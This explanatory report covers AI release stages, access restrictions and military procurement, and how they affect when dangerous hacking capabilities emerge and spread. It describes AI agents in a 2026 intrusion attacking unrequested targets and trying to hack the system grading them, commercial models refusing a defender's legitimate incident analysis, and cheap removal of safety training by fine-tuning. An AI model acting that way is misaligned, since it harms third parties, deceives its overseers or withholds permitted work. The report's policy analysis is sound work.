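# How developers' access limits and military AI programmes affect the emergence of dangerous AI capabilities

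## What it means to restrict a dangerous AI capability

General-purpose AI models learn from very large collections of text, images and computer code, and can then write, reason and operate software. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological weapons or running weapons without human control. The companies that build the most capable models limit who may use them and for what. Governments delay some releases while buying the same models for their armed forces. People disagree about whether these actions change how soon dangerous capabilities appear, or only who gets them and when.

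### Who builds, buys and tests the models

Four American companies matter most: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). xAI is now called SpaceXAI and will be renamed again, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. These companies mostly keep their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners run. The leading Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, more often publish open weights, which let anyone download the numbers that make up the model. Some American companies also publish weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Meta does so for its Llama models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in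 August 2025.

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys from the American companies. It fell out with Anthropic over whether a supplier may prohibit particular military uses.

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced models, and both bodies have been renamed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella,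 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Documents therefore use three different names for the American office, depending on when they were written.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the office's current duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for national security risks. The page names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first such agreements, which the office made with Anthropic and OpenAI under its original name. The office has also tested models jointly with its British counterpart before deployment, and NIST lists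 assessments of open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which anyone can download, including the testers.

### One model at five stages

Suppose a developer sets out to train a better general-purpose model and ends up with one that is very good at hacking.

Training begins with a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by a period of refinement. It produces a file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. The ability to hack is contained in the weights and can emerge without anyone aiming for it. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026, to break into computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In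 an experiment by Anthropic's researchers, the company's previous best model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

At this point only the developer's research staff can use the capability, and the developer can shelve or delete the model. But the developer may not know that the capability exists. Testing can miss a dangerous capability because new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

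The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly do this to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. At this stage, staff and any automated agents they run can use the model's hacking ability. The developer alone can withdraw that access, unless someone steals the weights. It could neither monitor nor switch off a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

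The developer may then allow restricted access, offering the model only to outsiders whom it or a government has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). These users query the model over a network without receiving its weights, so the developer can cut off any of them at any time. But it cannot recall what they have already obtained, and an exploit that a user has saved will still work after they lose access.

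When a developer releases a model to the public through a hosted service, anyone who opens an account can use it for anything the developer doesn't block. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the host can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. In principle, the developer can therefore take the capability away from everyone.

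Hosting a model does not fully contain its capabilities, though. Users sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Another developer can also collect the model's outputs and train a "student" model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it can spread an advanced capability even when the original model's weights stay private.

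Publishing the weights is the last stage, after which nobody can withdraw the capability. A hosting site can remove the file, which deters casual users, but other copies remain, and anyone who has one can retrain the model or run it unobserved on private machines. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Licences do not make up for this loss of control. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. They also distinguish open weights from open source, a term that traditionally covers the code and data as well. Without those, a user cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but the weights alone are enough to adapt or misuse it.

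Many models do not go through every stage. Developers never publish the weights of most of the strongest American models, while a developer committed to open weights may move a model from internal deployment to published weights with almost no stage in between.

### Emergence and diffusion

In this story the capability came into existence once, during training, and everything afterwards concerned who could use it. Emergence is the moment a trained model first has a capability, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use it. Machine-learning researchers sometimes reserve the word for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, but here the ability need not appear abruptly. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to other developers, governments and users. It includes a rival training its own equivalent from scratch, even if nothing passes between the two companies.

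Toh and Jain argue that debates about release confuse decisions about how capable a system may become with decisions about who may obtain a given capability. Debates about timing similarly confuse delaying a model's release with delaying the capability itself. A company that announces it is holding back a model already has the capability and may be using it every day. Holding the model back can still be worthwhile if a rival matches it some months later, since the aim may have been only to allow time to repair software.

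Stopping diffusion for good looks much harder than slowing it. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. She writes that a model that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often be matched a couple of years later by one that runs on a laptop's gaming chip. A terrorist group needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. A policy aimed at the frontier has to cover only a handful of very large developers, but one aimed at a fixed level of capability has to cover more people every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) concludes from a similar argument that society will also have to prepare for capabilities it has failed to contain.

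*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) emphasises the interval between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors, because that is the time available to build defences. Publishing the weights of a model that has the capability ends the interval immediately. Otherwise, its length depends on how fast others catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

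Harm is distinct from both the emergence and the diffusion of a capability. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, argues that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk from AI depends on how models are contained and deployed rather than on what they can do. On that view, a fairly ordinary model with no enforced limits on its actions could do real damage, and an organisation can reduce that risk on its own systems without owning a leading model.

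### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Developers can't easily delete a model's hacking ability and keep the rest. One example is the ability to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that someone can exploit to compromise a computer's security. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave Mythos Preview about a paragraph of instructions to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and either reported nothing or produced a bug report with a demonstration attack. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any machine that accepted a network connection.

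Up to this point, a defender and an attacker do the same work. OpenBSD's maintainers could use the report and its demonstration to confirm and fix the flaw, and an attacker could use them to knock out a firewall. The defender then has to write a patch and get it onto every affected machine, while the attacker needs only one machine whose owner has not installed it.

Defensive projects have relied on the same skill. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in real software, as well as others that were already there.

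A filter that blocks every request to find vulnerabilities also blocks software maintainers, not just intruders. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could weaken security by slowing the spread of defensive tools. This is one reason to vet users rather than requests. Biology poses a similar problem, since a model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment may help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon.

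### The restrictions, and the stage at which each one acts

A developer can apply five main restrictions:

- A usage limit is a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses, and it acts during restricted access and hosted release, when the developer can still cut off a customer who breaks it.
- A safeguard is a technical measure, such as a trained refusal or a filter on requests, and it acts mainly at hosted release, since vetted users may get a looser version and anyone with the weights can strip it out.
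- Restricted access acts between internal deployment and general release, by letting in vetted users and nobody else.
- Delayed release prolongs internal deployment or restricted access by putting off whatever stage would come next.
- Withheld weights act at the final stage, by keeping the model on servers where the developer can monitor and withdraw it.

Governments have a different set:

- Purchase terms act on the government's own use, through restricted access or a hosted service, by making a contract depend on what the supplier permits or forbids.
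- Pre-release review acts at the end of internal deployment, when officials test a model before its developer releases it.
- Export controls on models act from restricted access onwards, by barring some foreign users from a hosted service or from the weights.
- Export controls on chips act on training, by making it harder for foreign developers to assemble the computing clusters that leading models require, and they can also limit how widely those developers run a finished model.

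Chip controls are the only item on either list that directly affects whether dangerous capabilities emerge, and they affect only developers abroad. Toner thinks they are a realistic way to reduce the number of players who can train leading models, but useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

Developers could also pause training or filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from retraining an open-weight model for harm. But filtering suits knowledge contained in identifiable documents, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. The kind of hacking ability that Carlini and colleagues describe grew out of general programming skill, so filtering it out would probably make a model worse at writing software.

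## Five views on what sets the pace

Most of these restrictions apply only after a model has been trained, so their supporters rarely expect them to stop a dangerous capability from emerging. Supporters mainly hope to gain time, while critics doubt that the right people will benefit from it. Five views cover most of this debate, and a person or company can hold several of them. Anthropic, for instance, has restricted access to Mythos Preview, has called for slower training and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but it resists the Pentagon's claim to decide alone how the military uses Claude.

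### Restricted release buys time for repairs

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to selected companies and software maintainers instead of the public. Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. Such capabilities will soon spread, perhaps to people who won't use them safely.
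3. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws.
4. Defending the world's software might take years, while AI will improve substantially within months.
5. So defenders should get the model first and start now.

Carlini and colleagues help explain why defenders might need the time. The single run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but repairs take far more labour. To avoid flooding maintainers, Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious reports by hand before passing them on. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic's rules give them up to 135 days before it publishes a flaw's details. If Anthropic had released the model to the public in April, attackers could have spent those months searching for the unpatched flaws.

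The same researchers expect defenders to gain the advantage over time. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first ran at large scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Yet fuzzers have since become a standard defensive tool. The researchers think the same will happen with powerful models, and that developers will eventually use them to catch bugs before new code ships. They are less confident about the transition, when attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly, and they propose restricting releases during that period.

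This can all be true even if the restriction is temporary. Anthropic said it eventually wanted its users to have models as capable as Mythos Preview, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), a software developer without access to the model, also considers extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. He remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he found signs of the danger that did not come from Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, reported that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month. Willison also found the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was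 about 27 years old.

OpenAI accepts most of Anthropic's reasoning but objects to giving so few partners access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announced a pilot scheme for vetted defenders, predicted that several providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some of them with open weights. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from OpenAI, goes further, treating worldwide availability as almost certain and asking whether democracies can turn a temporary lead into lasting defences. It argues that limiting the models to a very small number of approved partners misses the central problem, because criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier models and won't wait for better ones. The organisations that need protection include small hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Many of them couldn't run a leading model themselves, so OpenAI planned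 to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. OpenAI calls the whole approach "controlled acceleration".

In practice, companies differ in how they choose their users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers published criteria and identity checks, which it hopes to automate, with stricter vetting for models that refuse fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, who works on cybersecurity research at OpenAI, objected to anyone "picking winners and losers" among defenders.

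In practice the two companies' approaches were closer than that remark suggests. OpenAI also at first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model for security work, only to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them. The remaining question is how many users to admit, since each additional user is another defender but also another possible source of leaks.

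### Restriction delays the wrong people

OpenAI's worry about small hospitals becomes a broader objection if restriction doesn't hold back serious attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small organisation that defends its own network often can't do any of these things. If capable adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives the adversaries a head start over the people it should protect.

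Commey derives this from a formal model, and it holds only if adversaries really are faster. Even then, developers shouldn't necessarily publish their weights, because publication also helps opportunistic attackers, who would never have stolen or rebuilt the model, and nobody can recall published weights. Access may also do little for defenders who are slow to turn it into working protection. Any of the four policies Commey compares, from permanent control to open weights with almost no restrictions, can come out best depending on how much these considerations matter. So the paper gives a reason to ask whom a restriction would delay before imposing it, but it doesn't make a general case for openness.

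An incident in July 2026 illustrates the worry. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Commey recounts that the company's response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading commercial models. These refused requests that contained real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an intruder. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive material away from outside companies. The obstacle was a safeguard rather than a list of approved users, but it likewise delayed a defender during an emergency. Commey cautions that nobody has run a matched comparison, so the case can't show how often this happens or how much difference GLM 5.2 made.

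Whole countries may be in the small defender's position. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* from the uneven distribution of computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with the specialised processors that AI needs. Other countries usually have to choose between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending data to a foreign provider. Published weights let such a country adapt a model that somebody else paid to train.

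Gomes argues that taking that option away does not remove the demand. People use forbidden tools, depend more heavily on foreign clouds or move to providers outside Western regulation. The paradox in Gomes's title is that activity that could be audited moves to places where almost nobody can audit it. There is some evidence of such displacement. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither case involves restricted weights, but both suggest that people work around controls when they badly want what the controls restrict.

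Gomes also argues that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. In one experiment, researchers spent less than $0.20 to undo the safety training of an OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's customisation service. A ban on publishing weights would not prevent this.

But Gomes, like Commey, does not recommend unrestricted release. Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services that poorer users can afford. For open models, Gomes proposes chips with built-in safeguards that would keep verifiable records of large training runs, and an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Gomes admits that older chips would remain outside these controls for years.

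Some substitutes for Mythos Preview may have existed when Anthropic restricted it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. The post also objects to letting any one company direct the defensive effort, because a company with a finite staff and budget will miss flaws. Some of those flaws may be in software that runs a hospital or a power grid, whose users had no say.

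Commey points out that a developer earns subscription revenue from controlled access whether or not it improves security, and so may restrict access more than is good for society. Companies that profit from openness have the opposite bias. Both interests were visible in 2026, when Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, noted that OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not sign.

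### Limits on release come too late

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own internal tests of hacking ability, which it had run with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified the main driver as IM1, a research model used only inside the company. Limits on release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the model.

People who want to slow AI development generalise from cases like this. By the time of release, a developer may have been using a dangerous capability internally for some time, with the limited outside oversight that Charnock and colleagues describe. Theft of the weights, or a model that acts against its developer's wishes, can cause a disaster even if no outside customer has access to the model. A company that waits until release to be careful has therefore already run much of the risk, so they argue that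 the pace of training and internal deployment needs controlling.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for coming to support a slowdown. One is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He fears that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misguided but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars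 of damage.

Amodei's view has changed. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can study how and why. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

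He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could examine training processes as well as finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

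In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that this is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap is also the main reason to want rules that bind every company, since one that slows down alone may lose its place.

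Support for a slowdown extends beyond Anthropic. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards.

An American slowdown might let China catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. This holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Amodei relies more on keeping American export controls in place while the two governments talk. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

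Some who agree with Amodei about the danger doubt that his company is helping. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad exchange because he finds even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

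### The elected government should decide

Only a government can enforce a slowdown that binds every company. US officials also claim the final say over how the armed forces use a model and, increasingly, over who else may have it.

One view is that the military should be free to put the models it buys to any lawful use, and should buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses. Voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what those people may do, but nobody elects the head of a software company. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation can veto national policy, and if it can alter or switch off its model, it might do so during a crisis.

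Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same point more rudely, telling Congress that an "ideological lunatic" runs Anthropic and "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. White House policy also addresses the worry about vendors switching systems off. As Commey summarises it, a June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially modifying mission systems on their own initiative.

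On this view, limits on the military should come from law, which applies to every supplier and which voters can change. Even someone who shares Anthropic's scruples about military AI might object to giving the power to set limits to a supplier with different scruples.

The case for a government role in release decisions starts from the danger to outsiders. If a model can break into banks and power grids, most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers and have no contract to rely on. A government can represent them and draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse the model. The Trump administration came to this position reluctantly. Axios reports that it originally aimed to be as hands-off as possible, but began to shape who gets the most advanced systems as they grew more powerful. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, reported that officials opposed Anthropic's plan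 to give more companies access to Mythos Preview. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest leading models.

Anthropic has asked the government for more supervision of model releases, although Hegseth accuses the company of wanting to decide alone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further. He called for mandatory tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving officials the power to stop or discourage the deployment of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe, but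 warns against overly broad powers. Schneier on Security likewise argues that these decisions are too important for one company and predicts eventual regulation.

Anthropic's position is consistent. A law on release would bind its competitors too, whereas giving up its limits on military use would remove a check without replacing it. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether existing law is already a sufficient check.

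It also matters which part of the government decides. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating through contracts gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates them, and that the agency's terms become the administration's policy by default. Other agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions. If the government should decide because voters can hold it to account, a public law passed by Congress seems better than terms the Pentagon negotiates with one company.

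### Military demand makes the danger worse

Critics of military AI, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, think it unwise to let the government set its own limits on the AI it buys. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argues that the government is buying more AI while promising fewer safeguards than it did under the Biden administration's memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced. The earlier memorandum came with a framework that prohibited certain uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC finds no such framework in NSPM-11, which instead tells agencies to change their policies and contracts to adopt AI faster.

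The market may weaken suppliers' own limits in the same way. After talks with Anthropic broke down, the Pentagon made new deals with other leading AI companies and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Other developers can see that if they keep a limit, they may lose the customer, who will probably get a similar model anyway. If several companies can supply an adequate model, the least restrictive one in effect sets the terms.

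Legal scholars add a danger that would exist even if military models were no more capable than civilian ones. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that the people who work for the executive branch are a significant check on it. Soldiers and civil servants have varied values and interests, which typically differ somewhat from the president's, so a leader who needs thousands of them to carry out an unlawful order has to consider that some may refuse. Replacing them with AI systems would remove that obstacle. By this reasoning, the Pentagon's appeal to existing law is weaker than it looks, because the law has always relied partly on people to obey it. The institute proposes giving Congress a say over major government AI deployments, loosely modelled on the Senate's power to approve senior officials.

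These arguments concern limits and accountability. To show that military demand also speeds up the capabilities themselves, critics need to identify a capability that commerce would not have produced as soon, or at all. Offensive hacking is a plausible candidate, since few lawful private customers want to break into other people's systems. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to conduct offensive cyber operations with AI. Such work might teach a developer how to get more offensive skill out of a model than it would otherwise have tried to get.

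Rivalry between states could have a larger effect than any contract. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the emergence of these hacking skills was another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI". Critics can reply that if each dangerous capability is a reason to stay ahead, and staying ahead means building stronger models, then each capability helps to justify the next. Such military advantages may also be brief. In Ukraine, as Commey notes, cheap drones helped the weaker side at first, but the advantage eroded once both sides had them, and each had to pay for expensive countermeasures.

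The usual reply is that armed forces buy what companies have already built. Mythos Preview fits this account well. Its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which ordinary software companies pay for, and government agencies began testing the model as Anthropic rolled it out, despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. NSPM-11 lets agencies adapt commercial or open-source systems when standard commercial access doesn't meet their needs, which suggests that the administration expects many of its models to originate outside government. If the reply is right, cancelling every military contract would barely change when the next dangerous capability appears.

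Critics could accept all of that and keep half of their position. A military that had no part in creating a capability can still use it in ways its developer would have forbidden, and can penalise developers for forbidding certain uses.

### Six questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether to fear an unaccountable company more than an overmighty government, and evidence won't settle it. But the five views also make different predictions about six matters of fact:

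1. Does limiting a model's release slow the emergence of dangerous capabilities, or does the developer keep training and using stronger models at the same pace?
2. How long does a restriction last before others match the model, and how much do vetted defenders repair in that time?
3. Does restriction delay capable attackers for longer than it delays ordinary defenders?
4. Can a supplier make a military respect limits on the use of its model?
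5. Do military programmes produce dangerous capabilities before commercial developers do, or adopt them afterwards?
6. Have US government controls on releases and chips delayed dangerous capabilities, or have they only changed who gets them and when?

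## Whether limiting release slows the capability itself

A limit on release comes too late to affect whether the restricted model has a dangerous capability, but it might affect the next model. A developer that holds a model back earns less from it and learns less from users, so it may train the successor later or on fewer chips. But the developer can keep using the model internally, including for research on the successor. Restricting releases should therefore slow later capabilities if sales and user data drive progress, but should make little difference if internal use does. Commey's model of release can't show which is true, because it begins with a laboratory that already has the capability.

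### What a withheld model costs its developer

Leading developers need enormous computing clusters. Customers pay for part of them, and investors pay for the rest, largely because they expect more customers later. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an interview transcript, quotes an Anthropic executive who calls the returns to the most capable models "extremely high especially in enterprise" and describes this as "a core thesis of our business". If that is right, keeping its newest model off the market would hurt a developer's finances more than withholding any other model.

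ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November. This was the largest listing on record, but the money would not cover a $100 billion computing commitment by itself. Anthropic therefore has to keep selling models or keep persuading investors that it will.

A short delay is fairly cheap by comparison. If customers would pay $10 billion a year for a new model, holding it back for six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion in sales. The lost sales would take eight years to match what Anthropic raised in its listing. The true loss would be smaller, because some customers would keep paying for an older model and the developer would save the cost of serving the new one. But a long restriction could cost more than this estimate if customers moved to a rival and stayed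 there.

Withholding a model also frees chips, because developers can run research and customer requests on much the same hardware. Suppose a company uses half its chips for customers and half for research, and a fifth of the customer half would have served the new model. If the company withholds the model and customers don't simply use older ones more, it can move a tenth of all its chips to research, which then has 20% more computing power than before. A restriction on release could therefore speed up research for a few weeks or months. Lost revenue affects research more slowly, by reducing the number of chips the company can afford to buy the next year.

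Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on 30 November, the day it announced that it had delayed its next model. Amodei published a long essay on regulation at the same time, so the rise may not reflect only what investors thought of the delay. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a developer loses its funding as soon as it slows down.

User data may matter less for dangerous capabilities than for others. Customers show a developer where its model fails in fields such as tax law or radiology, and the developer's own staff can't easily replace that feedback. But an AI company's staff write and test software as part of their jobs, so their own use of a model can reveal a great deal about how well it programs. Mythos Preview's programming skill made it good at hacking.

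### Internal use and the speed of research

The best public evidence on internal use comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. ABC News reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

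Anthropic similarly says in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from growth in computing or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

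A developer can get this kind of help from a model without selling it to anyone. That makes the METR estimate strong evidence that release matters little, but the estimate doesn't separate the help Anthropic gets from unreleased models from the help it gets from models already on sale. Outsiders also can't check most of the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

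Internal use has limits too. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes an Anthropic paper reporting that human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the company's code. According to the paper, Claude also lacks "taste", the judgment to choose the next step without a human prompt, and it is unclear whether today's training methods could supply it. If current trends continue despite these limits, Anthropic expects computing power to become the main constraint on progress.

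If AI takes over most of the research work, the developer with the most chips can do the most research, and sales help to pay for chips. So the two mechanisms probably matter over different periods. Over weeks or months, a developer can use a withheld model at full strength on chips it has already bought. Over several years, a developer with nothing to sell would probably fall behind, unless its investors were unusually patient.

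### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model could already break into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to a group of research models that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI began refining them in May and June through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. IM1, the model chiefly responsible, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models.

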